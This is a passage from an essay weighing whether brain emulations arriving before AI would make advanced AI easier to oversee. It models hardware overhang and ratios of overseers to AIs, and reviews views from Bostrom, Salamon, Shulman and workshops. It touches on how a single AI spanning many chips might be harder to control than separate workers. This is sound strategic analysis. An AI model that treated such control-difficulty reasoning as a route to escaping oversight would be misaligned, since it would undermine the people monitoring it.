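The emulations hardly help with oversight here, because 10 million of them add little to a biological population of eight billion. There would be eight people or emulations for each AI, compared with 400 in the world without emulations. Reaching 400 would take about 390 billion emulations. AI research would also start about seven times as fast, if progress rises with the square root of the hardware.

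The other case resembles Sandberg's hope. There is no ban, but AI needs an insight that would take 10,000 human researchers 40 years to find. Without emulations, chips double every four years, so there are about 100 billion of them when AI arrives. Suppose instead that emulations arrive at the start and need only 20 chips each, so the world can run five million straight away. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 1.8 million emulations could find the insight in three years. Even if chips doubled every year, there would be only 800 million chips when AI arrived.

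| | Ban, no emulations | Ban, with emulations | Missing insight, no emulations | Missing insight, with emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips when AI arrives | 200 million | 10 billion | 100 billion | 800 million |
| AIs on a tenth of the chips | 20 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 80 million |
| People and emulations per AI | 400 | 8 | 0.8 | 100 |

A simple head count makes the overseers' position look stronger than it may be. Bostrom suggests that AI might combine all the available computing power into one enormous intellect, while emulations would gain only in speed and numbers. AI running on a billion chips might then be much harder to control than a billion separate workers.

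The softer arrival also comes 37 years sooner. Bostrom's discussion of cognitive enhancement suggests that the lost time might matter less than it seems. If AI arrives sooner only because people are thinking faster, they may do the same amount of thinking about safety beforehand. That is reasonable for theoretical work, but treaties and habits of trust between countries grow out of experience, and biological people would have only three years of it.

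The case with the ban looks more likely. A long halt is the most plausible way for emulations to come first, and if it holds back AI research while emulations go on buying chips, it builds up an overhang. The better case requires emulations that run on 20 chips each, rather than the 20,000 estimated at the beginning, and nearly two million of them must be free to work on AI.

### What other people concluded

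Early opinion among people who studied the question favoured emulation. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to advanced AI. One reason she gave was that emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make later AIs easier to monitor.

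Shulman reported a more guarded version of this view in a forum comment. He said people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought the world would probably be safer if emulations came first, but held this view only "unstably in the face of further analysis". He explained that a singleton based on emulations seemed more likely to turn out well than an AI designed for ease of development rather than safety. The overhang does little to weaken that reason, since a singleton could decide what its hardware ran, but the reason is much less reassuring about a competitive emulation economy.

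Shulman also distinguished between thinking that emulation first would be better and thinking that people should work towards it. Research on scanning and neuroscience might produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the worst of the three technologies, because its makers could copy parts of the brain without understanding them or reproducing human motives. Shulman presumed that speeding up emulation would mean work on scanning or neuroscience, not on faster chips. In his notes, Bostrom also prefers work on scanning, partly because it makes hardware more likely to be the last ingredient, which would slow the first takeoff.

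A 2011 workshop reached a similarly divided position. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes its report as giving humanity roughly a 14 per cent chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first, which is an 86 per cent risk if everything short of a win counts as a catastrophe. With a 5 per cent risk from emulation, going through both transitions would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by even one percentage point. Yet the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because that would probably bring superintelligence sooner.

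Eth still prefers emulation first. If a team of carefully chosen emulations could not build a safe AI, he argues, biological people would be even less likely to manage it. That is a good argument about the team, but the two teams might not face the same task. In the case with the ban, the emulations' AI would start with 50 times the hardware, and anyone else with access to those chips could build one too.

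*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is much more doubtful and describes emulations as useful mainly under a global moratorium on AI. It gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if they were, a 10 per cent chance that the world could sustain a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 per cent. The moratorium would have to restrict chip purchases by emulations as well as work at AI laboratories. Otherwise, each year spent waiting for safety research would add to the hardware that AI could use when the moratorium ended or broke down.
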